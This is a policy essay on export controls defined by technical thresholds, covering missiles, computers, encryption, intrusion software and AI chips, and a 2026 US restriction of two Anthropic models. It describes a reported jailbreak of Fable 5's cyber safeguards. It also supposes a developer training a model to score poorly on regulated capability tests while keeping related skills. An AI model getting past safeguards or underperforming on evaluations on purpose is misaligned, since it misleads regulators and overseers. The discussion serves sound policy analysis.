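Export controls are the longest-running attempt to regulate technology by its measured performance. Governments have limited the range of missiles, the speed of computers and the length of encryption keys, and companies have had decades to respond. The results have varied widely. The two numbers that define the main missile limit have not changed since 1987, while the American limit on computers rose almost a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002.

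An export control is milder than a capability ban. It usually requires a licence instead of forbidding the sale, and a company can normally make and own the same item at home without a licence.

### Control lists and catch-all controls

A control list names the goods, software and technology that need an export licence, and defines most of them by technical parameters. An exporter compares a product's specifications with the relevant entry on the list. If the product exceeds the limit, the exporter needs a licence even to sell to an honest customer, though the government may grant it readily.

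Groups of countries negotiate many of the entries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 40 members in 2006, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), with 35 members, covers missiles, drones and the technology for making them. Both are voluntary, so an entry binds a company only once its government has written it into national law.

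The wording of a control can matter as much as its numerical threshold. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines a part as "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. It defines "capable of" much more broadly, to include anything suitable for the purpose, even if nobody configured it that way. Under the annex, for example, any memory circuit built to military specifications would be "capable of" operating in a guidance system. By these definitions, a ban on AI models specially designed to help with weapons would cover almost nothing, because general-purpose models have many other uses, while a ban on models capable of helping could cover much of the market.

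No list can include every useful component, so governments add catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items based on their end use or end user. Under the MTCR's guidelines, members must require permission to export an unlisted item once they have told the exporter that the item may be intended for delivering nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The American Entity List restricts exports by end user, naming foreign organisations to which exporters may not sell certain goods without a licence.

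Catch-all controls resemble use bans. Nobody has to measure the product, but officials need to know who is buying it and why.

### Computers

In the 1990s, the United States rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated the figure from a machine's design, without running a program on it. The rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy freely, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost no fast computers. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, India and Russia.

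| Date | Fastest computer a third-tier buyer could get without a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The government raised the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. To set the August 2000 figure, officials asked manufacturers what they expected to sell in the following months. The answers included an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS, so the government chose 28,000. It therefore based the threshold on which computers were about to go on sale rather than on what a foreign army could do with them.

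By law, the president had to justify each increase in the limit to Congress, covering foreign availability, potential military uses and the effect on national security. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, compared the August 2000 justification with an earlier study. The study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit, but the justification mentioned only 22.

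GAO called the whole control system ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. A research centre in India had one, and another Indian facility was advertising its own design despite being on the Entity List.

"Ineffective" may be too strong a word for these controls. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The audit noted that the new 190,000 limit would let countries of concern buy computers they had had trouble building themselves. The old limit had probably slowed them down, even if it couldn't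 stop them.

Regulators also relied heavily on the companies they regulated when they raised the threshold in 2002. An industry coalition asked for the change, and the president's report predicted that ten named manufacturers would soon sell machines near the new limit. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. Commerce did no formal study of foreign availability because it thought industry had made its case informally. The government also could not monitor how buyers used many of the computers already exported to China, so end-use checks could not make up for a weak threshold.

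The United States made this change before the other Wassenaar members agreed to it. They accepted the same figure in December 2002, and the American control list followed a year later, according to the *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

#### A new measure in 2006

By then, few experts defended MTOPS. The figure depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. Real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The rating also counted short, simple operations that cheap processors could now do quickly for video and sound, which brought home computers' ratings closer to those of scientific computers.

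The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. This counts only high-precision arithmetic, the kind that scientific simulations need, and weights it by the type of processor:

APP = Σ (Wᵢ × Rᵢ)

*Rᵢ* is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. *Wᵢ* is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a series of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. A vector computer therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a computer built from ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. Vector machines were expensive, made to order and especially useful for some military work, so the weights gave them a stricter limit.

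The bureau considered more accurate measures that included memory or connection speeds. It rejected them all, either because they were hard to define or because they needed even more confidential data from manufacturers. A legislature choosing a measure of AI capability would face the same trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking.

The new formula did not solve the clustering problem. The bureau expected manufacturers to be making processors rated at 0.0384 by the end of 2007, and 20 of them together would exceed the limit of 0.75. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (GAO, 2006) found that officials could not document why they had chosen that limit. Of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now go to countries such as China without a licence. The Defense Department replied that computers lasted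 only three to six years, so many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that computers the Pentagon considered obsolete could still be useful to other countries' militaries.

Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit again in December 2009, according to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### Missiles

The MTCR's strictest category covers rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these systems, whatever the buyer wants them for, and may never export the factories that make them. This case is the closest of the five here to a capability ban.

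A US working group tentatively chose the numbers in June 1983, based on estimates of what a new nuclear power would need, according to Richard Speier's history of the negotiations, quoted in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. An employee of a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead such a country was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group took the range from a map of Korea, the smallest region where it expected such missiles to spread. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, traces the range instead to the Soviet Scud-B, which flew 300 kilometres and was the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. Either way, the limit was based on a danger that didn't change when manufacturers brought out better missiles.

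#### Range against payload

A missile can fly further with a lighter warhead, so an exporter could advertise a short range by assuming a heavy warhead. China's M-11 reportedly carried 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres. China argued that the regime did not cover the missile because its range was below 300 kilometres. The United States replied that the M-11 would fly more than 300 kilometres if it carried 500 kilograms. In October 1994, China accepted that a missile's "inherent capabilities" determined whether the regime covered it, but Wolfsthal notes that no Chinese official said publicly that the M-11 was over the limit.

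The annex now requires governments to consider this trade-off. It defines range as the furthest a system's design would let it fly when fully fuelled and on its best trajectory, regardless of operational restrictions. The equivalent in AI testing is full elicitation. A missile's maximum range is much easier to determine than a model's full capability, because engineers can calculate the best trajectory from physics but have no way to calculate the best possible prompt.

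#### A missile that stopped at 290 kilometres

India and Russia agreed to develop the BrahMos cruise missile together in 1998. Russia belonged to the regime and India did not, so they limited the missile's range to 290 kilometres. According to Janes, the basic air-launched version carries a warhead of 200 to 300 kilograms, well below the regime's payload limit. Range still mattered because a second, less strict category covers systems that can fly 300 kilometres with any payload.

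India joined the regime in 2016, and within months the two countries agreed to double the missile's range. Sources told The Hindu that this would require only "slight re-engineering" (*Range of BrahMos to be doubled*). By 2019 the range was 500 kilometres, according to Masterson (2019), *India Boosts Range of BrahMos Cruise Missile*. Later work aimed at 900 kilometres, partly through software changes, and engineers can also upgrade older missiles, according to Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With ‘Enhanced Range’ of 900 km*. China also appears to limit the range of the missiles it exports. Its CM-302 flies 280 kilometres, while the Chinese forces' versions of the same missile fly 460 to 500, according to Quwa's *Pakistani Munitions*.

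These missiles complied with the range limit, and a buyer without the maker's help may never get more than the advertised range. But BrahMos shows that a system can fall just below a threshold and need only a modest change to exceed it.

#### Drones

The annex defines a drone's range as the distance it can fly one way at its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. This makes sense for cruise missiles, but it also puts large reconnaissance drones, which are meant to return, in the strictest category. Few people worried about this while such drones were rare.

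Once many countries wanted drones, the United States began asking its partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2017 to relax the rules for slower models. In 2020 it acted alone and began treating selected drones that flew below 800 kilometres per hour as part of the regime's less strict category. Guidance in January 2025 allowed more case-by-case decisions, and that September the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which the regime has never covered. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that an American official told Reuters the aim was to keep Turkey and China from dominating the market. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

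The largest exporter reinterpreted the regime's thresholds for drones without changing the numbers. Congressional Research Service analysts say the regime's standards are widely regarded as effective, and quote a former official's warning that an exception for drones could justify later ones for missiles.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, credits the regime with stopping or slowing programmes to build Scud-like missiles in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. It attributes this largely to the United States and its allies leading the technology in 1987 and being able to agree to withhold it, conditions that no longer hold. It also argues that refusing to sell American drones helped Turkey and others build their own industries. This is plausible, but those countries had other reasons to want domestic suppliers, and CSIS favours exporting many more missiles and drones to allies.

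### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key. American officials wanted intelligence agencies and police to be able to read intercepted messages, so they limited the key length of exported products.

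Until 1996, encryption with keys longer than 40 bits was on the same list as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then allowed exports of 56-bit encryption if the manufacturer planned to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. At the end of 1998, it allowed exports of 56-bit products to any buyer, and of 128-bit products to banks, medical organisations and online merchants in selected countries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). But 56-bit keys were already weak by then. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had found one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

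Encryption key length is one of the easiest parameters to check, since a programmer can read it in the specification. But a long key doesn't help if the rest of the program is badly written. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that customers could not judge how strong a product really was, so they sometimes chose foreign products over American ones that looked weaker but weren't.

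American companies responded by selling weak versions abroad, and foreign companies sold stronger ones. In June 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. An industry group that opposed the controls helped fund the survey, and a count of products doesn't show how many people used them. Still, a foreign government that wanted strong encryption could get it.

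The German company Brokat started with online banking software that had stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a presidential advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. At most a tenth of Brokat's revenue came from encryption. The controls may therefore have reduced American firms' sales of software built around encryption, as well as of encryption itself.

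In January 2000, with free-speech lawsuits also under way, the government mostly replaced limits on key length with controls on who could receive the product. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed products with keys of any length to go to companies and individuals after a technical review, except in seven sanctioned countries, including Iran and North Korea. Foreign governments still needed a licence for products that weren't on general retail sale. Programmers could publish open-source encryption online if they sent the bureau a copy or a link.

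The same rule let companies lengthen the keys in products that had already passed review. A company official only had to certify by letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed. So in many products, a version the government had restricted for years differed from one it freely allowed by a single setting.

Programmers left support for short, weak "export-grade" encryption keys in their software after the export limits ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many modern browsers and websites into using those keys.

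### Intrusion software

In December 2013, Wassenaar members added an entry for surveillance software to their control list. European companies had been selling programs that let police and intelligence agencies take over a suspect's phone or computer, and some customers were using them against journalists and dissidents. No numerical threshold separates such programs from harmless ones, so the drafters described how the surveillance software works.

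They defined "intrusion software" as software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences, and that also extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The entry controlled the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

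Security researchers objected that their work fitted this description. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit to prove it is real, then sends the details to the company that makes the program, which may be abroad. Companies also hire specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Requiring a licence for each exchange could delay repairs by weeks while criminals were already using the flaw. The drafters had not meant to control ordinary research, but the rule covered technology for developing intrusion software, which could easily include an explanation of how an exploit worked.

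The United States proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The government dropped the draft and returned to its Wassenaar partners to renegotiate.

In December 2017, Wassenaar members revised the entry. They kept software for generating or delivering intrusion software on the list, but narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with it to "command and control", which describes a surveillance company's product better than a researcher's. They also exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry, with a broad licence exception. Exporters lose the exception if they know that someone will use the item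 on a computer system without its owner's permission, so this control too came to depend on use as well as capability.

The entry had some effect where governments applied it. Italy required its surveillance company Hacking Team to obtain export licences, and in 2016 withdrew the general licence that had covered most of the company's exports. But the United States acted against the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in 2021 by adding it to the Entity List, which did not require officials to show that any product met a technical definition.

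A ban on AI systems able to carry out cyberattacks would face the same objection. Defenders want models that find flaws in software, and finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. The 2017 exemptions depend on why people exchange the information, whereas a pure capability ban would apply regardless of purpose.

### AI chips

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the chips used to train large AI models. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing.

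Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 scores 4,992 with either 16-bit numbers (312 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (624 × 8), because it is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. An exporter therefore could not lower the score by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. The A100 was 4% over the processing limit and exactly at the limit for connection speed.

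Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800, which had a processing score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but was legal because its connections were slow. Slower connections do hinder chips when thousands of them work on one model, but engineers can partly compensate with software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

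#### The 2023 revision

In October 2023, the United States dropped the limit on connection speed and used processing power alone, now called total processing performance (TPP), to decide whether the rule covered a chip. The A800 and H800 therefore both needed licences. The A100's TPP is 4,992, the same figure as under the earlier calculation.

A buyer could still have got round a limit on single chips by ordering more small ones, just as buyers of computers had done in the 1990s. The new rule therefore added performance density:

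performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimetres

The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04. The rule covers any data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600. If a company cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and a density of 6.04, so each would still need a licence. If it cut the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not be covered. The drafters accepted this gap, presumably because linking many small chips becomes steadily less efficient.

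A lower tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it was just outside both definitions. It also moved data to and from its memory faster than the H100. The formula did not include memory speed, which matters greatly for running a finished model.

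Gaming chips are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was over that limit, so the company made a version for China, the 4090D, with 11% fewer processing cores.

#### From thresholds to case-by-case decisions

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. No published threshold had changed, so the licence requirement worked like a catch-all control. By August, officials had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government receiving 25%.

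A January 2026 rule added the new policy to the regulations. The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence, but chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800. Exporters must also meet conditions such as independent testing in the United States. Unlike the 2023 formula, the new threshold includes memory speed.

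It is hard to tell how much these controls have slowed Chinese AI. The best Chinese models still trail the leading closed models by some months, but nobody knows how large the gap would be if Chinese companies could have bought every chip they wanted.

### Redesign to fit under a threshold

A company that redesigns a product to stay below a limit is obeying the law, and sometimes the redesign achieves what regulators wanted. A missile that really can't fly more than 290 kilometres is less dangerous than one that flies 500. Whether the rule has worked depends on how much danger the redesign removes and how easily someone can restore the lost capability.

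The A800 did badly on the first count because the rule let Nvidia choose which feature to reduce, and Nvidia reduced the one that mattered less. Regulators later removed that choice. BrahMos did better at first because its shorter range limited what India could hit, but its makers could restore the range with modest changes. Encryption with 40-bit keys was much weaker than encryption without the key limit, but customers could buy foreign products with longer keys.

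An AI developer would have even more room to redesign. It could train a model to do poorly on the kinds of task the legal test covers while leaving related skills intact, much as Nvidia cut connection speed and kept processing power. It could also stop training just below the threshold and expect customers to make up the difference with better software. Chip engineers can calculate a chip's TPP exactly before manufacturing starts, so they know how close to the threshold they can go. An AI developer would be less certain how its model would score, so a cautious company might leave a wider margin. But a company that could rerun the official test in private would soon learn how close it could go.

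Regulators can respond by testing several related abilities and keeping some of the test tasks secret. They also need to be able to revise rules quickly. The chip rule took a year to correct and the entry on intrusion software took four, while several generations of AI models can come out in a single year.

### Why some thresholds lasted

The missile limit lasted because the danger it addressed stayed the same and few civilian products came close to the limit. Neither was true of computers. The military wanted to keep a lead over its rivals, so the right threshold depended on what everyone else had, and ordinary computers improved so fast that the limit had to double roughly every ten months.

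| Case | What the threshold was based on | Did ordinary products reach it? | How could a buyer get round it? | Who could supply the item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | The weight of a simple nuclear warhead and a useful distance | Rarely, until large drones became common | By obtaining help to extend the range | Few countries in 1987, many now |
| Computers | What manufacturers were about to sell | Constantly | By linking uncontrolled machines | Mostly American companies and their partners |
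| Encryption | Key length | Yes, in browsers and banking software | By using foreign or free software | Companies in at least 35 other countries |
| Intrusion software | A description of what the software does | Yes, in defensive tools | By writing it | Anyone with the skill |
| AI chips | The leading chip of 2022 | Yes, in gaming chips | By using more chips or renting them abroad | Very few companies |

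An AI ban defined by capability can share one important strength of the MTCR's missile limit, which is that it targets a fixed danger. Legislators would have no reason to relax a rule against AI systems that help a novice make a biological weapon merely because models had improved. They could define the rule by what a person can achieve with the system, just as the MTCR's drafters started from the weight of a warhead.

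In most other respects, AI looks more like the cases where thresholds did not last. Ordinary models keep improving, and the skills that make them dangerous are often ones that customers pay for, so commercial products will probably reach any fixed limit. Governments would then be under pressure, as they were with drones, to either restrict a popular product or reinterpret the rule. Users can also combine models and tools to exceed the limit, as buyers did with computers. Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, and once a foreign developer has published a capable model, a national ban mostly restricts domestic companies.

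The main uncertainty is how long the number of suppliers will stay small. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, which makes control easier, as it does for advanced chips. But an advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, while an open-weight model with similar abilities may follow a hosted one within months. A threshold on AI capability might therefore work well for the first few developers to reach it, then lose much of its effect as others follow.

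AI capability is harder to measure than what was controlled in any of these cases except intrusion software. An exporter can read key length from a specification and calculate a chip's total processing performance or a missile's range from its design, so two honest engineers should get nearly the same answer. Even with measures this reliable, governments increasingly relied on judgements about the buyer. They could do the same for hosted AI models, because the developers can check who their customers are. This would turn part of a capability ban into a licensing system, in which trusted laboratories could use a model that the general public could not.

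## What happened when the United States restricted two AI models in June 2026?

The US government has applied export controls to AI models twice. In January 2025, it published a rule with a compute threshold, then withdrew it before companies had to comply. In June 2026, it restricted two Anthropic models by name, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without publishing any threshold. It lifted the restriction 18 days later.

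### The 2025 rule on model weights

The January 2025 rule put model weights on the American control list for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted most weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The rule controlled only copies of the weights, so foreign customers could have kept using a hosted model.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) instead describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the government had no working control on model weights by the time it became worried about Anthropic's Mythos models.

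### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its first Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, and limited access to it. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary system of government testing before release. Officials told Anthropic that its next release would be the first test case, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

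On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a limited group and Fable 5, the same model with added cybersecurity safeguards, to the public. Within days, Amazon reportedly told the government about a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. A White House official said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

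On 12 June, senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, urged Anthropic in a series of tense calls to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report ran in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic employees.

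Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic disabled them for all customers within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company said only that it had to do this "to ensure compliance". Five senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that Anthropic did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

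### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, published the administration's version the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. The table compares his account and those of unnamed officials with the accounts of Anthropic and people close to it.

| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
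|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak made possible | Use of Mythos's full hacking abilities, in effect a cyberweapon | Finding a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find |
| How Anthropic responded | It brushed off the warning, and Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable | It never refused a fix, and the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes |
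| Whether officials could reach Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| Whether China was a reason | A China-linked group may have gained access to Mythos, according to one anonymous source | The White House did not mention this when it discussed the jailbreak |

The accounts of Anthropic's response may differ less than they seem to. An official who thought the danger was urgent could easily have taken a request for more time as a refusal.

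The disagreement about the jailbreak itself is more important, and a test could largely settle it. According to Anthropic, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company found that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak. But the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the company could say only that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. The officials may have seen something more serious, but outsiders can't tell unless the officials publish it.

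Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. More than 80 executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026), critics argued that Fable gave attackers no unique advantage because AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. Their view carries some weight, although many of them use such tools for defence and had lost a useful one.

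The order also raised suspicion about the government's motives. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic for months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection between the fight and the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A published threshold would have let either Anthropic or the government show whether officials had singled the company out.

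### A control without a threshold

Lutnick's order restricted two models by name. It did not specify a forbidden ability, a test or a score above which a model needs a licence. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he did mention a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

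Legally, the order was an "is informed" letter, which the bureau uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Lutnick relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military intelligence. The regulation lets officials require a licence when they see an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users, and they have discretion to decide which risks are unacceptable.

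This makes the order closer to a catch-all control than to a capability ban, though officials were clearly worried about the models' abilities. But the order covered every foreign person, whatever they wanted the models for, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for that.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" rather than on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did the work of assessing models. He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision, and said that such letters do not need that review. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications, so the bureau shut off two models worldwide with less review than it would require for a single licensed sale.

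Members of Congress from both parties tried to find out what standard the department had applied. On 18 June, in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), four House members asked for the technical evaluations. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process in the law it cited. The five senators were still asking for the standards on 3 August. They wanted to know how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer can repair, and a capability that is itself an unacceptable risk.

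Anthropic said that its own staff, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company expected that someone eventually would, and argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. It said that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a standard, halt nearly all new releases. A regulator writing a future rule would therefore have to decide how much a jailbreak must unlock, and how easily, before the model becomes illegal.

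### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the talks continued in private. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Lutnick did not elaborate on that promise.

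Fable stayed offline for four more days. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Mythos, the version without Fable's cyber safeguards, became available again before Fable because the government had approved its users. A strict capability ban could not have ended this way, because neither safeguards nor user approval changes what the weights can do.

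### Is using a hosted model an export?

American law treats sending controlled technology abroad as an export, and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export." Neither category clearly covers a customer typing a question into an AI model and receiving an answer. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented."

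Rozenshtein argues that the government's case is strongest if it is controlling the models' weights, which are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

The government could instead try to control the model's answers. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for operating a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But that would cover only some answers, and Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole. To justify the order this way, he would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

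A control on any use of the running model is the hardest to justify under existing law. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

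*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says the government's best reply would be that access allows distillation and so might amount to releasing the technology. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude that version. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow, difficult copying should make access to a model a controlled release when it does not do so for software.

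That analogy seems persuasive for ordinary customers. It is weaker for a rival that sends millions of questions to copy the model, but a narrower order could have dealt with such a rival.

Other laws don't fit much better. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could use a holding category on the control list once it has identified technical parameters for the models it is worried about. Developers would then know which thresholds concerned the government. But unless Congress or a court extended the law to remote access, a listing would not settle whether the bureau could stop a foreigner from using a model hosted in America.

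No court has ruled on whether Commerce had the authority to restrict the models. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access.

### Are model weights protected speech?

Even if Congress gave the bureau clear authority, a developer could argue that the control violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent comes from the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence.

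In 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for Bernstein. It held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, and that applicants had no guarantee of a quick decision or a review in court. The ruling is a weaker precedent than people often suggest, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the judges decided again.

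An essay in Lawfare argues that the reasoning does not extend to model weights, because people read and write source code, whereas weights work only as instructions to a machine. The digital-rights group EFF, which challenged the encryption controls in court, disagrees. It argues that software also conveys ideas and technical knowledge, and that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns.

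The distinction between code and weights is reasonable for communication between people, since nobody learns an idea by reading a list of weights. But researchers study published weights to find out how models work, and a ban on publication would stop them from sharing their own. Restricting a hosted model raises a different issue, because its weights stay private and customers lose the chance to ask questions and read the answers.

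Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Based on the objections in Bernstein's case, these might be published criteria, a deadline for the decision and prompt review by a judge. Lutnick's order had none of them. A capability ban with a clear threshold would leave officials less discretion and would probably be easier to defend, though a court could still find that it restricted too much speech.

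### Voluntary testing after the restriction

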